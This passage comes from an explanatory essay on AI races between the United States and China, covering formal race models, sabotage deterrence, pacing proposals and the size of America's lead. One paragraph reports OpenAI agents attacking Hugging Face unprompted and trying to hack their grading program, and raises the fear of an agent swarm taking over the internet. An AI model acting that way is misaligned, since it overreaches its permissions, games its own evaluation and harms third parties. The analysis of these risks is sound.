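This result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, which counts improvements at every stage of development and has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. Putting that figure into their formula and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the estimated gain of 9% would exceed. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing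 much faster than threefold, each unit of it has achieved less, and the threshold is higher.

The estimate of 9% also depends on what engineers report about their own work. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and the document that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four times. Favaro and Clark, of Anthropic, report that the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures are strong evidence that AI is speeding up some of the work, but engineers can misjudge their own productivity, and the amount of code they add is not a direct measure of progress.

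Researchers must also test their ideas, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest into experiments. If AI proposes more improvements than a company has the chips to test, better proposals will not speed up progress much.

A shortage of chips for experiments makes a runaway less likely, but it favours whoever has more chips. Anthropic makes this advantage central to its case, arguing that more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms. It cites a projection that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A successful developer can also spend its revenue on more chips. Yet Anthropic claims only that American models are "at least several months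 ahead", and it attributes the narrowness of the gap to China's use of smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. America's enormous advantage in chips has not so far produced a comparable lead in models, and Anthropic predicts that it will only if governments close those routes.

Faster AI research need not make a country more powerful, either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. A computer can check in moments whether a program runs faster, so AI may improve rapidly at such tasks while it struggles with work whose results take months to judge. A company could then get far ahead in AI research while its government gained little power.

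### Theft and sabotage

A leader can use its advantage only if rivals neither copy the technology nor stop the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which would protect a company against a top-priority operation by the best-resourced states. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three. A rival that stole a model's weights could erase most of the lead at once if it had the chips to run the model and the skill to improve it. The Manhattan Project was among the most secret undertakings of its time, but Soviet spies got key information out of it.

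A rival that cannot copy a project may try to wreck it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to make this threat the basis of a stable peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the national commission of 2021, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. A state that saw its rival pushing towards superintelligence would first sabotage the project secretly, then openly attack it through computer networks and, as a last resort, strike its data centres. Since each government would expect this, neither would make the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such threats cost less and are less likely to fail than trying to win the race.

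Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but doubt that it would last. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need less computing power and can spread it over more places, so an attacker would have fewer obvious targets. If developers learn to keep hackers out, an attacker would be left with only missiles. Cyberattacks have also rarely done severe, well-aimed damage, even in wars between capable states. And a government might fire on a building because it mistakenly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there.

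Rendall and colleagues add that it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, especially while most officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They expect that states would be more willing to take the risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An attack might also happen outside the United States. The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing could move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the best chips, if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

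These criticisms weaken the case for MAIM as a way to keep the peace, but they do little to reassure a leader, because a threat too uncertain to stop a project could still lead to a war over it.

### What the rival would do

Restraint achieves little if the rival is going to race anyway. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no such race yet, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models had open weights. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. They also doubted that the US government was consistently racing, since it had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

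Some of this evidence has weakened. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models closed, and the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. But a government can want a strong AI industry without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman make the same distinction about the United States, which they say could seek a general technological advantage without a crash programme.

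Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that an American crash programme would give Chinese officials a reason to start their own. They think American restraint would make a Chinese race substantially less likely, but they don't estimate how much less likely, which a government that feared domination would want to know.

The most specific argument in Anthropic's paper about what the rival would do with victory concerns repression. Dictators have always been limited by their need for people to watch, arrest and punish others, and AI could remove that need. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and says that China's exports of such technology have helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

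Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they worry that America would not stay democratic. Any company, project leader or security agency that controlled a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, and could stage a coup much more easily. Courts, elections and a free press give the United States better protection than China has, but they work slowly and in the open, while a race favours speed and secrecy.

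### How the premises may defeat themselves

Someone could share all these doubts and still think the premises are probably true. Katzke and Futerman therefore grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that governments know it, then argue that racing is extremely dangerous under those assumptions.

If the winner can dominate everyone, a country that is losing has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. American writers have given China cause to fear such domination. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese leaders could reasonably read this as a plan for their own downfall.

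If AI would give the leading country a decisive advantage, winning the race becomes more valuable, but losing control of the AI also becomes more harmful and more likely. AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too. And if a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, developers will have very little time to find out whether their methods of control still work on the new system.

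Katzke and Futerman also pose a dilemma about secrecy. If China can steal the technology, an American project helps China to keep up. If it cannot, it may attack. They see three ways in which the United States might escape a serious risk of war, and reject each:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
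- The United States might hide how far it had got. But a project of this size uses so much energy, equipment and skilled labour that China would probably notice.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. But then the race would be close, and neither side could spare time for safety.

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers into losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the technology. Governments have faced the first two in earlier arms races, but those races offer little guidance on the third, because a battleship or a missile could not start pursuing its own aims.

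As in the worked example, a smaller prize weakens the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, so they conclude that a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Someone who still expects the winner to dominate could accept their point that mutual racing is more dangerous than it looks and still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

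### The racers' best reply

A supporter of racing can accept nearly all of this and answer that restraint is dangerous too. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. It puts the chance that China will build one if it holds back at 20%, and it considers Chinese domination and loss of control equally terrible. It should then go ahead, because holding back is the greater risk.

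Making both disasters worse does not change this. As long as the government considers them equally bad, it need only compare how likely they are. A larger prize defeats the case for racing only if it also makes war or loss of control more likely, so much depends on whether a rival would attack. Supporters of racing can cite the doubts that Rendall and colleagues raise about attacks on a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety, but this depends on how large the lead is and whether the leader would slow down.

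But the example leaves out some of the risks of racing. Suppose that even if the United States keeps control of its AI, there is a 15% chance that the race leads to war or that China wins it. The chance of disaster from racing is then 10% plus 15% of the remaining 90%, or 23.5%, which makes holding back safer. An agreement with inspections might also lower the chance that China builds a superintelligence. If it cut that chance from 20% to 5%, the United States should hold back even on the original figures. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. A government that doesn't believe them, or has no such agreement, still has to choose based on the odds it faces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a government should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, because they think no government could be certain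 of that.

Another response is to make a weaker claim, as Anthropic does, that AI brings a large advantage but not domination. If so, the follower has less reason to start a war, and an AI that escaped control might do less damage. But losing the contest would also be less terrible, so a government should take less risk to avoid it. Anyone who says that the United States could never accept a Chinese lead, but that China would tolerate an American one, has to explain why the two governments would see the same danger so differently.

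## How racing changes the chance of disaster

In formal models of AI races, the chance of disaster depends on the competitors' choices. Competitors in these models generally take more risk when they act separately than they would if they could act together. The models' results seem to differ on whether competitors are safer when they know how capable their rivals are.

### Trading safety for speed

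*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented an early model of an AI race, which others have since extended. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *x*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

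A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which can make up for any lack of skill if μ is below 1 but often cannot if μ is 5.

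Suppose two teams compete and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins half the time. If one lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(2*e*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(2*e*), or zero if μ is at least 2*e*.

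With two teams, and μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity, *e*, reduces it to zero, because both teams then choose complete safety. With *n* teams the formula becomes 1 − μ/(*ne*), so if μ and *e* are both 1, the risk rises to 67% with three teams and 80% with five. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so its own precautions will probably make no difference.

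When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, strong teams can take more precautions, while weak ones take fewer. With two teams, a team's safety level is *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *x* is its capability and *e* is the enmity between the teams.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. The follower can match the leader's score by setting its safety Δ below the leader's, and this is worth doing if the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*. The leader therefore keeps its safety at or below Δ/*e*, so two teams that are almost equally capable take almost no precautions.

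The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 3, *e* = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowledge increases the danger, and ignorance is safest in every row. But they acknowledge that learning about a rival, rather than oneself, can raise or lower the danger. In the second row, it doubles the risk. A secretive race is dangerous there only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak, whereas an open race is dangerous whenever the teams are closely matched, which happens more often. In the third row, where enmity is lower, the open race is safer.

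Adding teams does not always increase the danger either. If each team knows only its own capability and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at μ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% at μ = 5. The risk can fall because a strong team is more likely to win when there are more teams, and strong teams are careful.

### Firms that can respond to each other

The teams in that model choose once and never react to a rival. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can each change speed at any time. Each firm's speed is between 0 and 1, and its capability, *A*, grows at that speed. Safety is a threshold, *X*, that rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, as researchers and institutions learn to cope with more capable AI.

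The danger depends on *D*, the distance by which the more capable firm is ahead of the safety threshold. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time, is:

- λ(*D*) = 0 if *D* ≤ 0
- λ(*D*) = λ₀ + φ(*D*) if *D* > 0

Here λ₀ is a jump in danger at the threshold, and φ(*D*) is a further danger that starts at zero and may grow with the distance *D*. If a firm stops developing, its existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up with them.

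Until a disaster, firm *i* earns exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ) per unit of time, where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. Its profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance by the same amount. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the safety threshold, and discount future profits at rate *r*. If both pace themselves at speed *g*, they face no danger and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). The whole stream of profits, as a multiple of today's, is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). If both race at speed 1, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like an extra discount rate. Racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Comparing the two, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

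λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth the firms get from racing, and the left-hand side is the rate at which racing puts all their profits at risk. If the hazard rises with distance, λ stands for the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one. With *g* = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the condition is λ ≥ 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 per unit of time, or a chance of disaster of at least about 9.5% in each unit.

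This condition says which outcome the firms would prefer if they could choose together. Whether they can keep to it is another matter. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm could gain by changing its own behaviour, and find two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | With these numbers | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.10 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.10 to 0.25 | Both racing and pacing |
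| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.25 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as the threshold for preferring joint pacing to a joint race. A firm that breaks away and races forever earns at least as much as it would in a joint race, however its rival responds. So if a joint race is worth more than joint pacing, either firm will break away.

The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race no matter what. The leader loses β from the rival's progress whether or not the leader slows down, so β doesn't affect the leader's choice. By slowing to the safe speed for a while, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth and avoids the hazard. Once the hazard is above 0.25, avoiding it is worth the lost growth, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

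When the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.25, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth five times current profits to each firm, and racing is worth four times. But neither firm can bring about pacing by slowing down alone.

Even firms that trust each other may be unable to start pacing if they leave it too late. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the other firm races to catch up. If safety is far behind, the leader would have to wait a long time, losing growth while still exposed to danger from its existing models, so it races for ever instead. A government that wants the largest possible lead would dislike this kind of pacing at any time, because the leader has to let its rival catch up.

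Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the safe speed.

### Should rivals know how capable the others are?

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn about progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks its word can then race unseen for the length of the lag and have a lasting lead by the time its rival responds.

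With a constant hazard and the same discount rate of 0.3, their formula implies that pacing holds with a lag of up to about 1.8 units of time at a hazard of 0.15, and up to about 4.6 units at 0.20. Below 0.10 pacing fails however short the lag, and above 0.25 it can hold however long the lag. Between those two hazards, secrecy makes disaster more likely, whereas openness did so in the second row of the earlier table.

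The two results are compatible because the competitors use the information differently. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns its rival is equally capable can only decide how much to skimp on safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm learns whether its rival is still holding back, and the rival knows that cheating will start a race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that openness can reduce the danger even when competitors choose only once. They keep the earlier set-up, with two states in place of the teams, but let luck affect who wins. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

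exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The parameter *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 0 the winner is random. As *m* grows, the outcome approaches that of the original model, in which the state with the higher score always wins. In the plotted case, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, knowing the rival's capability is riskier than knowing only one's own when *m* is above about 6. At that level, a state ahead by 0.1 wins 65% of the time and one ahead by 0.5 wins 95%.

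In a very decisive race, where luck matters little, two states that know they are level can each hope to win by cutting a few more corners. As luck matters more, cutting corners gains them less, and they quickly become more careful. Secrecy, by contrast, may lead a state that knows it is weak to take risks in a race it would have given up if it had known its rival was far ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. They illustrate the opposite danger with the first Sputnik satellite, which showed Americans in 1957 that a close rival was slightly ahead and led President Eisenhower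 to speed up a delayed satellite programme.

These cases fit the model but hardly test it, because they show how fast states built things, not how many precautions they dropped. Ignorance also cannot explain the whole missile race, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it discovered how far ahead it was.

A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the American and British governments were much surer that money and effort would produce a bomb. The United States later went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The war may also explain some of this urgency. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness is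 safer early in a race, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy is safer near the end. In 2023 they thought talk of imminent human-level AI was probably hype, a view that favoured openness. Someone who thinks the race is nearly over would conclude from the same model that secrecy is safer.

That advice assumes the states have no agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role if agreements are possible, because each state can make its behaviour depend on the other's. *The IAEA Solution* models one such pact, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If two bitter rivals are late in a decisive race and have no agreement, telling them that they are level is likely to make both less careful. If they have already begun to limit their pace, the same news reassures each that the other is not cheating.

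### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out how bad a disaster from superintelligence would have to be before stopping was in a state's own interest. In its model, each of two states either races or pauses, and a racing state that wins has an assumed 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The researchers chose this figure after considering surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often around 5% but who think other catastrophes are more likely.

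A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs both states *C*. Let *p* be the rival's chance of winning if both states behave alike, let *s* = 0.85 be the safety of racing, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *Wp*(1 − exp(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1,

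and to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sWp*(exp(*B*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the smallest *C* at which each state would pause:

| Situation | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any cost | 1.4 |
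| Follower with a 12% chance, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, two evenly matched states can keep a mutual pause if each thinks that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. But each will race if it expects the other to, unless it thinks losing control would be at least about nine times as bad as a safe victory would be good. A smaller advantage for the winner or more uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier.

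The last two rows are less encouraging for anyone who hopes the follower will copy the leader's restraint. If both states put *C* between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races anyway. The follower will probably lose if both are careful, so it gains a lot by cutting corners when the leader is careful.

The 15% figure matters less here than how Roussel and colleagues define a pause. In their model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. They therefore compare a risky race with a slow but completely safe one. The thresholds would change if superintelligence remained dangerous after a pause, or if the pause became a permanent ban, so that nobody could win.

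They also argue that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they once did. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley declaration and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people worry about AI, but it doesn't show that any government thinks disaster bad enough to give up a chance of winning the race. The American plan of July 2025 aimed for global dominance, which suggests that the White House did not think so. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

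### More than two competitors

Most of these models have only two players, but several American and Chinese companies build frontier AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies a larger race as AI increasingly does AI research. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, while much of the added danger falls on the others. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

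These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that three laboratories put half their computing power into capability research. The comparisons between policies are more useful. A single rule that slows all three laboratories cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If one laboratory slows to the same pace alone, the chance falls only to 57%, because the other two slow down much less. If the assumed risk is 25%, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%.

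In this model, more productive safety research lowers the danger, but the laboratories respond by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result because safety progress in their model raises the speed at which firms can develop AI without any danger.

Gan also considers a stronger form of openness than knowing how capable a rival is. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and Gan notes that foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

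### Disagreement about the danger

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that the firms know the hazard and so agree on it. Suppose instead that one firm estimates it at 0.05 and the other at 0.20, with the cutoffs still at 0.10 and 0.25. The first firm thinks a joint race is worth more than pacing, so it will break any agreement to pace. The second would much rather pace, but it will race if it expects its rival to. Better monitoring would not help, because the firms disagree about how dangerous AI is, and monitoring reveals only what a rival is doing.

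Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a related case, in which states agree on the chance of disaster but differ in how much they care about avoiding it. A state that cares a great deal takes fewer precautions when its rival cares little than when its rival cares as much as it does.

### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they model firms that maximise profits. A firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. A government would also have to consider the deaths of its citizens, which should make it more willing to pace. Rivalry between states may also be more intense, so that a rival's progress hurts a state almost as much as its own progress helps. In the model, β would then be close to α, and states would prefer joint pacing even if the danger were small. At β = 0.45, for example, the lower cutoff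 drops from 0.10 to 0.025. But the upper cutoff stays at 0.25, so states could still end up racing.

The model leaves out what governments fear most, which is being conquered by a rival that pulls ahead. A firm in the model that falls behind earns less and less, but it can resume development whenever it likes. If the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the threat of a renewed race would no longer deter cheating. States can also attack each other's data centres, which firms in the model cannot do.

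Roussel and colleagues point out that a state is not a single player either. An American president faces an election every four years and may put winning it ahead of the country's long-term safety.

A state may also be able to hide its progress for longer than a company can. A company usually has to release a model to make much money from it, and rivals then soon learn what the model can do. An army can use a system in secret for years, so states would find it harder than companies to sustain pacing unless they had some other way to check on each other.

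## Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some people accept both that AI is a race and that its dangers are shared, and conclude that a country must first get ahead to have time to be careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, made the best-known case for this. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, though nobody had told them to, and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

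In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had asked for mandatory testing of advanced models. Now he wanted developers to slow down as well. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
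2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

The second step depends on the lead. Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, those projects would pull ahead. He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

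### How others responded

Surprisingly, the heads of rival laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, all backed the call, as did Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had already signed a letter asking the government to help develop the tools for pacing.

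Trump called the warnings a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". David Sacks told the laboratory heads to slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Sacks is partly right, but in Gan's model one laboratory slowing down alone did far less good than a common rule. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the leading company set the pace.

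Chinese state media also criticized the essay. China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", and the Global Times, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. Yet China's minister of state security published his own essay on AI risk at about the same time. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told the Trivium China Podcast that China takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

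### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides have been moving at the same speed. The leader then halves its speed, while the follower carries on as before. Over the next 12 months, the follower makes 12 months' worth of progress and the leader makes six, so the follower catches up. The leader has taken 12 months to reach a point it would otherwise have reached in six, a delay of six months.

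More generally, if the leader is *L* months ahead and moves at a fraction *v* of full speed, a follower moving at full speed catches up after *L*/(1 − *v*) months. By then the leader has delayed its own progress by (1 − *v*) times that period, or *L* months.

| Lead | Leader's speed | Follower catches up after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 80% | 30 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
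| 6 months | 0% (a pause) | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 50% | 24 months | 12 months |

Pacing alone can therefore provide no more delay than the length of the lead, and going slower only uses up the lead sooner. If the lead is six months, a government that insists on staying three months ahead can use only three months of it. Amodei's extra year or two would require a lead of that length, unless the follower also slowed down. Four months earlier, Anthropic had asked the US government to secure roughly such a lead, of 12 to 24 months.

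### How large the lead is

The lead seems to be shorter than that. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. But Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often hold back their best models for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months, for a lead of roughly nine. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a lead of six and a half months across dozens of tests and quotes Sacks's estimate of six to nine months.

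These figures compare countries, while Mozilla's 4.4 months compared closed models with open-weight ones. People can easily confuse the two gaps because most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. But if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, the gap between closed and open models would make China look further behind than it was. A strong open model from an American company would narrow the gap between closed and open models without China getting closer to the US.

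An average also hides differences between fields. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest in agentic coding. A short lead there is worrying because agentic coding helps with both AI research and hacking. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, goes further, arguing in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, it would be very hard to slow down by exactly the amount of the lead.

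The estimated lead is longer when it is based on computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Judging by how capability has risen with computing power, this should put them about 13 months ahead.

### How distillation shortens it

The Institute for Progress attributes the missing six and a half months to distillation. A laboratory that trains on a stronger model's answers can skip much of the costly trial and error that produced them. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind keeps up with less effort. Chinese developers also save money by waiting, because training data that American laboratories buy at a premium gets much cheaper within months.

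In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of harvesting about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding. In September it reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the number of exchanges does not show how much a rival's model improved. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also used distillation to argue for tighter export controls. According to the Trivium China Podcast, the Chinese response is that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice and shows that the United States wants technological hegemony. This objection could hold even if distillation helps Chinese companies a great deal.

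American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect harvesting. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a coding model's reasoning also leaves its actions visible, because the model edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer.

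If Chinese laboratories depend on American models, they will slow down when the Americans do. Suppose they would be 13 months behind on their own, but copying always closes half the gap between what they could build alone and the American frontier, so they are six and a half months behind. If the Americans halve their speed, the Chinese laboratories' own work continues at full speed but they have less to copy, so they move at 75% of their old speed. They catch up after 26 months, by which time the slowdown has delayed the American frontier by 13 months, twice the measured lead.

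On these assumptions, stopping distillation would double the measured lead without allowing any more delay. The Chinese laboratories would start 13 months behind, but they would no longer slow down when the Americans did, so they would still catch up after 26 months. They would be further behind until then. Stopping distillation would allow more delay if copied models now help Chinese researchers with their own work, an effect the example leaves out.

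The 13-month figure is uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one. If a lead grows by the same amount each time that advantage doubles, nine to one would give a lead of about ten months. The evidence on how much distillation helps is also thin and comes partly from DeepSeek's experiments with its own R1 model.

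ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American developers would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. It is more optimistic about requiring companies to wait longer before releasing models, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from. But this would not slow development inside the companies, where models can already do harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, before any release.

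### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, objects that nobody says how large a lead would suffice. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. None of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead was far enough. Qian infers from American policy that the real answer is "the larger, the better", in which case the time to slow down never comes.

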